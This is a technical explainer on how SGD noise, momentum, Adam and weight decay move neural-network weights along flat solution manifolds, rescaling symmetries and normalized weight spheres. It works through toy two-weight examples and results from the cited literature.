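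## How can noise move weights where the loss has no slope?

Noise moves weights along the floor of a valley in the loss by repeatedly knocking them off it. Each kick sends the weights up one side, and the loss pulls them back down. If the valley's walls are steeper at one end than at the other, the weights come back down slightly nearer the end with gentler walls. Each shift is tiny, but the shifts add up because they keep going in the same direction.

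### One kick and its return

The simplest example has two weights, x and y, and the loss L = ½h(y)x². Every point with x = 0 has zero loss, so the line x = 0 is a solution manifold, and h(y) is the curvature across it. The slope across the line is hx, and the slope along it is ½h′x², where h′ is the rate at which the curvature changes with y. Both slopes are zero on the line but not beside it.

Suppose that a noisy step kicks the weights from the line to x = a. Under gradient flow, x then shrinks as ae^(−ht), while y moves at a speed of −½h′x². By the time the weights are back on the line, y has changed by about

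Δy = −½h′ ∫ a²e^(−2ht) dt = −h′a²/(4h).

The kick is as likely to go left as right, so *a* averages to zero. But Δy depends on *a*², which is positive in both cases, so the weights shift towards lower curvature.

An SGD kick a is η times the gradient noise. If the noise has variance s², the mean of a² is η²s², and the mean shift per step is −η²s²h′/(4h). In practice the next kick comes long before the weights have returned to the line, so they jitter around it at a typical distance proportional to √η. The mean shift stays the same because the kicks are independent, so products of different kicks average to zero and only the squares remain.

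For example, let h = 1 + y² and let the noise variance equal the curvature. With η = 0.01 and y = 1, the weights jitter about 0.07 to either side of the line and take about 50 steps to return after the noise pushes them away. They move along the line by only 0.00005 per step on average, but after 20,000 steps y has fallen from 1 to about 0.37.

The same effect moves the network y = w₂w₁x off the curve that gradient flow keeps it on. Each noisy step is straight and exactly perpendicular to the curve of solutions, but the path back is bent, so the weights return to a different solution. The loss's curvature across the curve of solutions is lowest at (1, 1), so noise moves the network from (2, ½) towards that point. The movement stops there, at the network's noise equilibrium.

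### Two time scales

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues proved in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) that this sideways push exists in networks of any depth and width with smooth activation functions. The proof covers about η^(−1.6) steps, where η is the learning rate, and the weights move a distance of about η^0.4 in that time. With η = 0.01, that is about 1,600 steps and a distance of 0.16, ignoring constant factors. Because the distance shrinks to zero as the learning rate does, the proof shows which way the weights start to move but not where they end up.

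*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) shows that SGD with learning rate η needs on the order of 1/η steps to reach the solution manifold and 1/η² steps to move noticeably along it. These are about 100 and 10,000 steps when η = 0.01, and about 1,000 and a million when η = 0.001. The exact numbers depend on the curvature and the noise, but the gap widens as η falls, and the loss curve can level off when the weights have barely begun to move along the manifold.

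To separate the slow motion from the fast, Li, Wang and Arora replace the current weights θ by Φ(θ), the point that gradient flow would reach from there. The pull of the loss doesn't change Φ(θ), since it only moves the weights along a path that ends at the same point. Only the noise changes it. If one unit of time stands for 1/η² steps, then as η goes to zero the weights follow

dY = Σ∥(Y)^½ dW + b(Y) dt.

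Here Y is the position on the manifold and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Σ∥ is the covariance of the part of the gradient noise that points along the manifold, which produces ordinary diffusion. The directed term b is the noise-induced flow, which comes mainly from noise pointing off the manifold, by the mechanism in the example above. It also includes a correction that keeps a random walk on a curved surface.

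Random kicks and directed shifts along the manifold both take about 1/η² steps to have a noticeable effect. Each kick has a variance of η²s², so 1/η² of them add up to a variance of s². The directed shifts are proportional to η², so over the same number of steps they add up to a distance independent of η. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, both effects remain, and the shifts move the weights towards a smaller product of the nonzero curvatures.

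The theorem requires a smooth loss, a vanishingly small learning rate and a manifold with the same number of curved directions at every point. ReLU networks do not have a smooth loss, and in any network the number of curved directions changes at points where a unit stops affecting the output.

### Label noise leaves only the directed flow

The equation becomes much simpler if the noise comes from adding a fresh random error ε, with variance σ², to the label (the target answer) at every step. Once the network fits all the original labels exactly, the squared-error gradient on example i is −ε∇f_i, where f_i is the network's output on that example. Every ∇f_i is perpendicular to the manifold, so the noise has no component along it and the random term disappears from the equation.

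The covariance of this noise is exactly σ² times the Hessian H. Substituting that into the directed term gives

dY = −(σ²/4)·∇∥ tr(H) dt,

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures and ∇∥ is its gradient along the manifold. In the two-weight valley this is the shift −η²σ²h′/4 per step. At an exact fit, the trace is also the average squared length of ∇f_i, which is the form in which Blanc and colleagues first found it. The flow therefore leads to weights at which the network's answers on the training data are least sensitive to small changes in the weights.

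Blanc and colleagues tested this by recovering an unknown 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Their model had 10,000 weights, so at least 7,500 dimensions were flat. Training error soon fell to zero both with and without label noise. The error on new measurements levelled off at a high value without label noise, but fell to zero with it, though much later than the training error, after a time proportional to 1/η².

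They also trained small ReLU networks to draw a curve through 12 points. Without label noise, five random starts gave five different curves, all with zero training error, while ten random starts with label noise ended close to the same simple interpolation. These experiments show the slow phase most clearly, although the experimenters added the noise themselves and the models were tiny.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, describe the same flow as training on the loss plus a penalty. The penalty has strength ησ²/B, where B is the batch size, multiplied by

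R = −(1/2η)·Σ_i log(1 − ηh_i/2),

with h_i for the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace. At larger ones it punishes steep directions more than in proportion. A direction with curvature 1/η contributes 39% more than a quarter of its curvature, and the contribution grows without limit as the curvature approaches the stability limit of 2/η. The theorem guarantees only that SGD at some time passes close to a point where the penalised loss has no slope, which need not be the point with the lowest penalty.

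Li, Wang and Arora prove more for one model with 2d weights. It predicts a number from d inputs by multiplying input j by u_j² − v_j² and adding up the results. In the true rule, only κ of the d coefficients are nonzero. If every input is +1 or −1, the trace is 4·Σ(u_j² + v_j²). For fixed coefficients, the trace is smallest when u_j or v_j is zero for every j, and it then equals four times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimizing that sum is a standard way to recover a sparse rule from few examples.

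From almost any starting point, label-noise SGD with a small enough learning rate finds the true rule given on the order of κ·ln(d) examples, where d is the number of inputs and κ is the number of nonzero coefficients. With 10,000 inputs and 50 nonzero coefficients, κ·ln(d) is about 460. Gradient descent without noise, started from very large weights, needs on the order of d examples. With 460, its error would still be at least 95% of the error from always predicting zero.

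This theorem about a simple model shows that noise can undo the effect of a bad starting point. It doesn't show that sparse solutions require noise, because gradient descent from small weights also favours sparse rules. The theorem also shows that the flow can change what a network computes, since the coefficients change along these data-dependent flat directions while all the answers on the training data stay the same.

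### When the movement stops

The flow stops once moving along the manifold no longer lowers the trace. It can also stop much earlier if the noise runs out. With clean labels and a squared error, the gradient on example i is (f_i − y_i)∇f_i. If the network fits every example exactly, every batch gradient is zero and SGD stays where it is, even if far better solutions are nearby. Damian and colleagues point out that SGD on clean batches cannot leave a poor global minimum if it starts there, whereas label noise gets it out. The noise also fades before the fit is exact, because its variance falls with the squared errors. If the loss drops exponentially, the weights can travel only a limited distance.

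Many practical networks never fit their data exactly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, reaches zero only if the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. In text, the same words are also sometimes followed by different continuations, so no model can predict them with certainty. Blanc and colleagues note that label noise is equivalent to keeping two copies of each example with slightly different answers, and no network can fit both. They suggest that data that are hard to fit could drive the same flow without added noise, but they don't prove it.

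Even label noise can't move the weights where the outputs stop responding to them. Corlouer and Mace (2024), in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, showed this with models of one or two weights that multiply the input by a polynomial P of the weights and train on targets containing random noise. The average loss grows as P², and the noise kicks the weights in proportion to the slope of P. If P crosses zero at an angle, as P = x does, the loss is curved there and the kicks continue. If P only touches zero, as P = x² does, the loss grows as x⁴, and the curvature and the kicks both vanish at the minimum. They call a minimum degenerate if it has a direction without curvature, and more degenerate the broader its basin is.

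One study compared the end points of many SGD runs with the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of each weight setting given the data. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on minima surrounded by the largest volume of nearly equally good settings. For example, a loss of x² stays below 0.0001 within 0.01 of its minimum, while a loss of x⁴ does so within 0.1, ten times as far. At a threshold of 0.00000001, the ratio is a hundred. The broader basin therefore takes a larger share of the probability as more data lower the relevant threshold.

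| Landscape | Where SGD went | Where the posterior concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| One weight: a curved minimum and a degenerate one | Out of the curved minimum, if the learning rate and curvature were high enough | The degenerate minimum |
| One weight: two degenerate minima, one broader | Nowhere; no run left the narrower basin | The broader minimum |
| Two weights: a line of minima, curved across, broadest at one point | Along the line to the broadest point | The broadest point |
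| Two weights: the same layout, but with no curvature across the line | To the line, and no farther | The broadest point |

With two weights and a curved line of minima, the SGD runs zigzagged. Batches pushed the weights off the line, and the slope beside it moved them towards the broadest point. This noise-induced flow led to the same place as the posterior, though the distributions along the way differed. When the line was straight, each run stayed at a constant distance from the broadest point, even though no barrier blocked it. The posterior still concentrated at that point because it depends on the volume around each minimum, while SGD depends on the noise at its current position.

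In the one-weight landscapes, a barrier separated the minima. Runs that began in the curved minimum crossed it at a steady rate, which depended more on the learning rate and the sharpness of the minimum than on the batch size. When both minima were degenerate, runs never crossed from one to the other, even with momentum. Corlouer and Mace say that escape is possible in principle but too rare to appear in their simulations.

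These toy landscapes use artificial Gaussian data and models that are linear in their inputs. The completely stuck cases also require a minimum with no curvature in any direction. Measured Hessians of trained networks nearly always have some steep directions, so the zigzag case is probably the better guide to real networks. The experiments do show that a theory of the Bayesian posterior doesn't necessarily describe where SGD ends up.

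A result from April 2026 shows the supply of noise drying up in a larger model. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks that multiply their input by N weight matrices in a row and learn to imitate a target matrix. The target splits into independent patterns, or modes, each with a strength s. The network learns them one after another, and a mode is complete when the network's own strength w for that mode equals s. The rate of diffusion of w is

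D = (η/B)·N²·(2(s − w)² + σ²)·w^(4(N−1)/N).

Without label noise, σ is zero, so D vanishes when w reaches s. With two layers, D peaks when w is halfway to s. With label noise, D stays above zero after w reaches s, so w keeps fluctuating with a variance of about ηNσ²s^(2(N−1)/N)/(2B). This agreed with simulations, in which the final strength of the largest mode was almost identical across runs without label noise and roughly normally distributed with label noise of variance 0.1.

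A change in w changes the network's function and raises its loss, so this is jitter across the solution manifold, not diffusion along it. The noise-induced flow needs this jitter and stops when the jitter stops. The formula can't be used to calculate how fast the flow would be, because it assumes that the weight matrices of neighbouring layers stay balanced in size, which fixes the weights' position along rescaling directions in advance.

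In these networks, noise mostly changed how long each mode took to learn, and the order stayed the same. Corlouer and colleagues also describe experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) on image networks and transformers that saw new data at every step. Switching from high to low noise partway through training led to the same solution as low noise throughout. This is evidence against a large lasting effect of noise when a network sees its data only once. The strongest evidence for the flow comes instead from long training on a small dataset with added label noise.

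### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Momentum changes how fast the weights move along a solution manifold, but not the path they take. *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) compares SGD with and without momentum near such a manifold and finds that the same equation describes the slow movement in both cases, provided the learning rates are matched. In the form of momentum that Kunin and colleagues used, each gradient eventually moves the weights by η/(1 − β) times its value. With β = 0.9, a nominal learning rate of 0.01 therefore acts like 0.1, and the weights move along the manifold about a hundred times as fast as they would without momentum.

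Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, does change the path the weights take. It divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) derived the slow equation for Adam and related methods in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*. The time scale is again 1/η², but with label noise the flow stops where the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, Σ√H_jj, has no slope along the manifold. This is because the average squared gradient of weight j is then proportional to H_jj, so Adam scales that weight's steps by 1/√H_jj. The sum of the gradients of all the H_jj, each multiplied by 1/√H_jj, is twice the gradient of Σ√H_jj.

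Suppose one solution has diagonal entries 2 and 2, and another has 5 and 0. The trace is 4 at the first and 5 at the second, so SGD's flow favours the first. The sum of square roots is 2.83 at the first and 2.24 at the second, so Adam's flow favours the second. Adam's flow can therefore favour a solution with a few steep weights if the others are flat.

Whether this helps depends on the task. Li, Wen and Lyu trained the sparse linear model with 10,000 inputs and 50 nonzero coefficients. As they added training examples, Adam's test error dropped suddenly at about 420 examples, while SGD's fell more gradually. They also trained linear networks with two and five layers to recover a low-rank matrix. As the theory predicts, Adam reached a lower sum of square roots but a higher trace than SGD. Its test error was higher than SGD's.

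Rotating the weights also leaves the trace unchanged, but it generally changes the sum of square roots. So the label-noise flow of SGD has no component along rotation symmetries, while Adam's can have one.

The proof assumes that the number of steps Adam's running average covers grows in proportion to 1/η² as the learning rate η shrinks, and its conclusion concerns long training with gradient noise. According to Li, Wen and Lyu, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) had argued that Adam with typical settings tends to increase sharpness over shorter periods when gradients are computed on all the data. A measurement could therefore show Adam increasing or decreasing curvature, depending on the noise and the length of the run.

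Weight decay complicates this account because it pushes the weights along the manifold directly. At strength λ, it moves them by ηλθ per step and takes about 1/(ηλ) steps to have a large effect. With η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, that is a million steps, far slower than the 10,000 or so for the noise-induced flow. With λ = 0.1 it is 1,000 steps, and weight decay will probably dominate. Weight decay and noise can also push the weights the same way. In the two-weight network, the squared length of the weights, w₁² + w₂², is the same as the trace, so both lead to (1, 1) and we can't tell from the end point which was responsible. Li, Wen and Lyu leave weight decay in Adam as an open problem, so their equation doesn't cover AdamW, the version with weight decay that many developers use to train language models.

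## What happens along rescaling directions between layers?

SGD moves the weights steadily along rescaling directions until the gradient noise is equally strong in the two layers. Gradient flow instead preserves the imbalance the layers had at the start, so the initial weights determine where on a rescaling orbit the network ends up.

### The imbalance that gradient flow keeps

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) extended the conserved quantity w₁² − w₂² of the two-weight network to deep networks with linear or ReLU units. Gradient flow keeps each hidden unit's imbalance C constant, where C is the sum of the unit's squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

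The gradient is perpendicular to the orbit, the set of weights reachable by rescaling. For a rescaled unit, this means that w_in·g_in = w_out·g_out, where g_in and g_out are the gradients for the incoming and outgoing weights. Under gradient flow, the squared length of the incoming weights changes at the rate −2w_in·g_in and that of the outgoing weights at −2w_out·g_out. These rates are equal, so the difference between the two squared lengths stays fixed.

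Summing the law over a layer's units gives the same law for the whole layer, and Du and colleagues show that this layer version also holds in convolutional networks, where many connections share one weight. If there is no activation function between two layers, gradient flow conserves an entire matrix, W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. Marcotte and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, the imbalances are the only independent quantities that gradient flow conserves whatever the data. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis build on this proof.

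In the two-weight network with target y = x, gradient flow from (0.1, 0.02) keeps C at 0.0096 and ends almost exactly at (1, 1). Gradient flow from (3, 0) keeps C at 9 and ends near (3.02, 0.33). Du and colleagues used this to explain why trained layers often have similar sizes. Common initialization schemes start with small differences between layers, and gradient flow keeps them small.

### The two-weight network with noisy labels

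Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, trained this network on labels y = x + ε, where x and ε are independent random numbers with variance 1. The loss on an example is r², where r = y − w₂w₁x is the error of the prediction. With k = 2ηrx, one SGD step on one example is

w₁ → w₁ + kw₂ and w₂ → w₂ + kw₁.

The step multiplies the sum w₁ + w₂ by 1 + k and the difference w₁ − w₂ by 1 − k. The imbalance C = w₁² − w₂² is the product of the two, so the step multiplies it by exactly 1 − k². It doesn't matter whether the label was too high or too low, because k² is positive either way.

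On the curve w₁w₂ = 1, the error r is just the label noise ε, and k² averages 4η². With η = 0.01, C shrinks by 0.04% per step on average, or by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 2,500 steps. For a network that starts at (2, ½), this gives:

| Steps | C | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 2,500 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| 5,000 | 0.51 | 1.13 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

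Arditi and colleagues plotted four such runs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step. Each fell quickly onto the curve and then slid along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The formula shows that w₁ + w₂ never changes sign as long as k stays between −1 and 1, so a run ends at (1, 1) if the sum starts positive and at (−1, −1) if it starts negative.

Larger batches slow the slide because k is then an average over the batch, so its positive and negative contributions partly cancel. With 100 examples per batch, the slide takes 250,000 steps instead of 2,500.

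C keeps moving toward zero only if training has both finite steps and noise. A finite step moves along the tangent to the curve of constant C, so it leaves the curve and lands where C is slightly closer to zero. Without noise, the steps shrink to nothing at a minimum and C stops changing.

*Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) compared three ways of training this network. Gradient descent on all the data kept C constant, and SGD brought it to zero. With equally strong random noise added to both weights, the spread of C grew without limit, because this noise, unlike SGD's, has a component along the orbit.

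### Every rescaling orbit has one resting point

For a unit with many incoming and outgoing weights, the change in C at each SGD step is

ΔC = η²(‖g_in‖² − ‖g_out‖²),

where the gradients are those of the current batch. The terms proportional to η cancel because the batch gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. The side with the larger gradient therefore gains length relative to the other.

Ziyin and colleagues use this to prove that each orbit has a single resting point. Multiply the incoming weights by α and divide the outgoing ones by α. The network computes the same function, but the incoming gradients are now α times smaller and the outgoing ones α times larger. If G_in and G_out are the mean squared gradients before the rescaling, the average change in C becomes

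η²(G_in/α² − α²G_out).

This is positive for small α, falls steadily as α grows, and crosses zero exactly once, at α⁴ = G_in/G_out. C falls when the incoming weights are longer than at the crossing and rises when they are shorter, so the weights move towards the crossing, called the noise equilibrium, from both sides. At (2, ½), G_in is 1 and G_out is 16, so α is ½ and the equilibrium is (1, 1), as in the runs above. If one of the two gradients is always zero and the other isn't, the equilibrium lies at infinity.

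The theorem covers any symmetry whose tangent J(θ) equals Aθ for some symmetric matrix A. The conserved quantity is then C = θᵀAθ, and each step changes it by η²gᵀAg. A finite equilibrium requires either weight decay or an A with both positive and negative eigenvalues. Rescaling between layers gives such an A. Scaling the weights before a normalization layer gives only positive eigenvalues, so without weight decay, noise makes those weights grow without limit.

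The theorem does not apply to rotations, because their matrices A are antisymmetric and give no conserved quantity of this kind. In an attention head of width 64, it covers the 2,080 independent ways of stretching the query and key matrices against each other, but not the 2,016 independent rotations.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin and colleagues checked the underlying arithmetic on a large network. With weight decay of strength λ, the imbalance at any time should equal the starting imbalance, shrunk exponentially by the decay, plus a running total of the differences between the squared gradients. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional image network, on Tiny ImageNet for 100 epochs and compared channels in its fourth and fifth convolutional layers. The formula matched the measured imbalance almost perfectly. They calculated the running total from gradients recorded during training, so the experiment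 confirms where changes in the imbalance come from but doesn't test whether the imbalance settles at an equilibrium. With strong weight decay, the imbalance decayed exponentially to zero. With weaker decay, they found no simple pattern.

### Equal noise does not mean equal weights

Weight decay and noise lead the two-weight network to the same point. A step with weight decay multiplies C by (1 − ηλ)² − k², so decay removes a fraction of about 2ηλ per step and noise removes a fraction k². With unit variances, the two effects are equally strong when λ is 2η divided by the batch size. For a learning rate of 0.01, this λ is 0.02 with single examples and 0.0002 with batches of 100. Ziyin, Li and Ueda concluded from this case that SGD noise acts like weight decay under a rescaling symmetry.

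The comparison breaks down when the layers have different shapes. Weight decay pushes the layers toward equal norms, while noise pushes them toward equal gradient noise. One example is a linear network y = UWx with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, where all inputs have the same variance and all label errors have the same variance. At the noise equilibrium, the squared norm of W is 78.4 times that of U, which matches the ratio of inputs to outputs. Weight decay alone would make the two norms equal.

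If both act, the average change in C is zero where

C = η(G_in − G_out)/(2λ),

with the gradients measured at that point. Strong decay therefore keeps the imbalance small, and strong noise allows a larger one. The later paper by Ziyin and colleagues accordingly rejects the idea that the two have the same effect in general.

Their main experiment used a linear network with 30 inputs, 40 hidden units and 30 outputs, trained to reproduce its input from labels with added noise. For two linear layers, noise has to balance in every direction of the hidden layer, which gives the matrix condition

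W Γ_W Wᵀ = Uᵀ Γ_U U, with Γ_W = E[‖r‖²xxᵀ] and Γ_U = E[‖x‖²rrᵀ],

where r is the vector of prediction errors and E is the average over the data. Under SGD, individual entries of the difference between the two sides moved close to zero, almost exponentially, and then fluctuated slightly. In further runs with different label noise but the same initial weights, SGD ended where the theory predicts, while gradient descent on all the data ended more than ten times farther from balance.

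Ziyin, Li and Ueda found similar results in a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, whose two layers ended with approximately equal norms, though the two noise terms balanced much more closely. They also proved that, in such networks, noisy labels keep both noise terms above zero for every hidden unit that is active on some inputs.

Noise balance doesn't always lead to a flatter minimum either. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of label noise by Xu and colleagues. Equal noise on all outputs selects the solution with the lowest curvature, which agrees with the label-noise theory of the previous section, but unequal noise can select a sharper one.

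The change in curvature can affect whether training is stable. Ziyin and colleagues trained a small matrix factorization from a common random initialization, and SGD diverged with a learning rate of 0.008. When they used 0.001 for the first 5,000 steps and then switched to 0.008, training remained stable, because noise had by then moved the weights to a flatter part of the loss. They suggest that this is one reason practitioners "warm up" the learning rate, raising it gradually at the start of training.

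### Steady movement, little wandering

In the two-weight network, every step shrinks C by a varying amount. Most of this variation averages out over 2,500 steps. C should fall to 37% of its starting value, and about two thirds of runs should end between 35% and 39%.

In larger networks ΔC can be positive or negative at any single step, but its random part is still only of order η². Over 1/η² steps, the steady part adds up to a change of order 1, and the random part to a change of order η. An ordinary random walk with steps of size η would cover a distance of order 1 in that time. Noise therefore makes the weights drift along rescaling directions to an equilibrium and then jitter slightly around it, with hardly any diffusion.

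The weights reach this equilibrium sooner when the noise is stronger. If one unit of time is 1/η steps, the rate of balancing is proportional to η/S, where S is the batch size, while the time needed to reduce the loss is roughly independent of noise strength. (In the text of the 2024 paper, the time to equilibrium is proportional to η/S, but in its equation the rate is.) In the two-weight network with η = 0.01, the weights return to the curve within about 25 steps near (1, 1) but take 2,500 to balance. With much stronger noise, the layers balance early and stay near an equilibrium that shifts as the network learns.

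### When the weights stop short

When a network fits clean labels exactly, the noise vanishes and C stops changing. Starting from (2, 0.4) with clean labels and the same learning rate, the two-weight network loses only about 0.03% of its imbalance before it reaches the curve. Ziyin and colleagues argue that this exception hardly matters for large language models, because there is far more text available than they can fit exactly. It matters more for image classifiers trained for many epochs on a fixed dataset.

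Gradient descent can also reduce the imbalance without noise if the learning rate is too large for the weights to settle. The weights then bounce from one side of the valley to the other, a regime known as the edge of stability, and k no longer goes to zero. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis derive how fast C shrinks during these oscillations. C stops shrinking once the curvature is low enough for the oscillations to die out. With their loss, ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², and a learning rate of 0.5, a network that starts near (2, ½) can settle as soon as C drops from 3.75 to 3.46, at about (1.93, 0.52), which is still far from balance. With two linear layers, bouncing along a single direction can change only one combination of the conserved quantities at a time.

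The fixed-point theorem shows which way C moves on average from each point of an orbit, but training also moves the weights between orbits, and the equilibrium moves with them. Ziyin and colleagues prove convergence only if the gradient noise remains strong enough relative to the weights on both sides and the equilibrium stays still. If the equilibrium follows a random walk with steady drift, they prove only that the distance to it stays bounded. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that SGD reaches the solutions they predict, and they leave momentum and adaptive optimizers such as Adam as open problems.

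### Transformers and Adam

Doubling an attention head's query matrix and halving its key matrix is also a rescaling. In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) tested whether this affects later training with AdamW. Starting from a checkpoint of a language model with 123.8 million weights, Kim scaled one matrix in each pair up and the other down, then resumed training. The validation loss was almost the same at the restart, but by the end the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) was 3.78 higher than in the unmodified run. Periodically making the norms of each pair equal again brought the final perplexity to within 0.02 of the unmodified run.

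Networks at different points on the same orbit can therefore learn differently, and AdamW didn't correct the imbalance in time to prevent the damage. But Kim imposed the imbalance artificially, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training leaves transformers unbalanced.

Adam also follows different conservation laws. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) studies a simplified Adam with no memory of past gradients, in which every weight moves at the same speed and the sign of its gradient determines its direction. In numerical tests, this process conserved nothing in two-layer linear networks or attention layers, but it does conserve |w₁| − |w₂| in the two-weight network.

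Noisy labels don't balance the layers of that network either. Each noisy step changes |w₁| and |w₂| by the same amount, so a network at (2, ½) jitters around that point and never moves to (1, 1). If real Adam's running average of squared gradients is long enough, the slow equation of Li, Wen and Lyu applies. Under that equation Σ√H_jj decreases, and on the curve this sum is proportional to |w₁| + |w₂|, so the network does move to (1, 1). Whether Adam balances the layers can therefore depend on the length of that average.

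Gradient descent and Adam differ more clearly under rotations. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) reports that transformers that start with different but equivalent query and key matrices remain indistinguishable under gradient descent, whereas Adam breaks the symmetry at the first step. With finite steps, gradient descent can keep the transformers indistinguishable only if their matrices differ by a rotation, because stretching changes the sizes of the gradients.

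Weight decay appears to couple query and key matrices even without gradient noise. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) reports experiments on transformers with one and two layers that used the full dataset at every training step, which eliminates gradient noise. The ranks of the query and key matrices (the number of independent directions each matrix uses) rose and fell together within a layer but not across layers, and stronger weight decay gave lower ranks. Exact balance would require equal ranks, so the result fits the theory, but experiments without gradient noise can't test the noise equilibrium.

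## Why do weight norms grow in normalized networks, and what stops them?

A weight vector that feeds a normalization layer gets longer with every SGD step, because each step is perpendicular to it. Weight decay stops the growth by shrinking the weights slightly at every step, and some training methods instead reset the vector's length after each step. The length doesn't affect what the network computes, but it controls how far each later step turns the vector.

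### A right triangle at every step

Let w be such a weight vector and r its norm. Because w is scale-invariant, its gradient g is perpendicular to it. The vectors w and −ηg are therefore the legs of a right triangle, and the new weight vector is the hypotenuse. By Pythagoras, r² increases by exactly η²‖g‖².

In this case, the resting point is at infinity, by the fixed-point theorem of the previous section. The growth doesn't strictly need noise, because the gradient on all the data also lengthens the weights, but near a minimum most of the remaining gradient is noise. Under gradient flow, r stays constant.

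Longer weights have weaker gradients. If w is twice as long, it has to move twice as far to turn by the same angle and change the loss by the same amount, so the slope is half as steep. With G for the length of the gradient at r = 1, the gradient at any other norm has length G/r. Each step then adds η²G²/r² to r², or about 2η²G² to r⁴. If G stays constant,

r⁴ = r₀⁴ + 2η²G²t,

and r eventually grows as t^(1/4).

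Some optimizers take steps whose length hardly depends on the size of the gradient. Adam moves each weight by roughly η. Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, sets all the singular values of the averaged gradient to one before each step. If every step has length ηu and is perpendicular to the weights, then r² = r₀² + η²u²t, and r grows as t^(1/2). Jiachun Li derives both powers in *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026).

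The second derivation is less secure, because Adam and Muon transform the gradient and the result need not be perpendicular to w. In a small language model trained with plain Muon, Jiachun Li measured an average cosine of −0.0007 between the weights and Muon's direction. Even a cosine this small can matter, because the Pythagorean term is also tiny. If each step is a thousandth as long as the weights, a cosine of 0.0005 changes r² by as much as the Pythagorean term does. We therefore can't determine from this measurement which of the two effects dominates.

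### Longer weights turn more slowly

An SGD step of length ηG/r turns a weight vector of length r by about ηG/r² radians. The direction of the weights therefore changes as if they had length 1 and the learning rate were η/r², which is called the effective learning rate. If the step instead has a fixed length ηu, the angle is about ηu/r and the effective learning rate is η/r. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) includes both forms.

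With η = 0.1, G = 1 and a starting norm of 1, SGD without weight decay gives:

| Steps | Norm r | Effective learning rate η/r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 1.32 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 3.77 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.9 | 0.00071 |

In the long run, the effective learning rate falls as 1/√t, both for SGD and for steps of fixed length, so norm growth acts like an unplanned learning-rate schedule. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) reports that in a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 without weight decay, the first layer's effective learning rate dropped tenfold over 50 epochs early in training. With weight decay, it stayed roughly constant within each stage of the learning-rate schedule.

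The weights keep turning, but more and more slowly. If successive steps are uncorrelated, the cosine of the angle between the weights at two times is the earlier norm divided by the later one. Between step t and step 2t, SGD therefore turns the weights by about 33 degrees, and steps of fixed length turn them by 45 degrees, however large t is. A turn that takes 1,000 steps starting from step 1,000 takes 100,000 steps starting from step 100,000. The noise-induced flow along the solution manifold also slows down, because its speed is proportional to the square of the effective learning rate. If that rate falls as 1/√t, the total distance grows only as the logarithm of t.

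### Weight decay and the angular step

Weight decay of strength λ multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step. The change in r² is then approximately

−2ηλr² + η²G²/r².

The first term grows with r and the second shrinks, so they balance at a single norm, where r⁴ = ηG²/(2λ). Putting this norm into ηG/r² gives the angular step at equilibrium:

√(2ηλ).

G has dropped out. A layer with strong gradients grows longer than one with weak gradients until both turn at the same speed.

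With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the angular step is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees. If successive steps are uncorrelated, 10,000 of them add up to a turn of about 1 radian. The expected cosine similarity between the old and new weights falls by a factor of 1 − ηλ per step, to 0.61 after 10,000 steps, 0.37 after 20,000 and 0.14 after 40,000.

Van Laarhoven derived the equilibrium norm by assuming the norm had stopped changing. He concluded that weight decay doesn't make a normalized network's function simpler and only changes its effective learning rate. His paper gives the equilibrium effective learning rate as √(η/λ), but dividing η by r² gives √(ηλ). In tests with a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for SGD was inversely proportional to λ, as expected if only the product ηλ matters.

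Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, called this product the intrinsic learning rate. They showed that r⁴ approaches its equilibrium exponentially, over about 1/(4ηλ) steps if the noise strength is roughly constant, which is 5,000 steps in the example. So the initial norm and learning rate have only a temporary effect. To test this, they trained a small image network on MNIST with three schedules, 500 times each. Once the schedules had the same ηλ, the average errors became almost identical.

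Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Spherical Motion Dynamics* that the norm converges even while the loss is still falling, if G changes slowly. They also measured the angular step in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001. The theory gives 0.0063 radians for plain SGD and 0.0046 with momentum of 0.9, and the layer they plotted closely matched both values.

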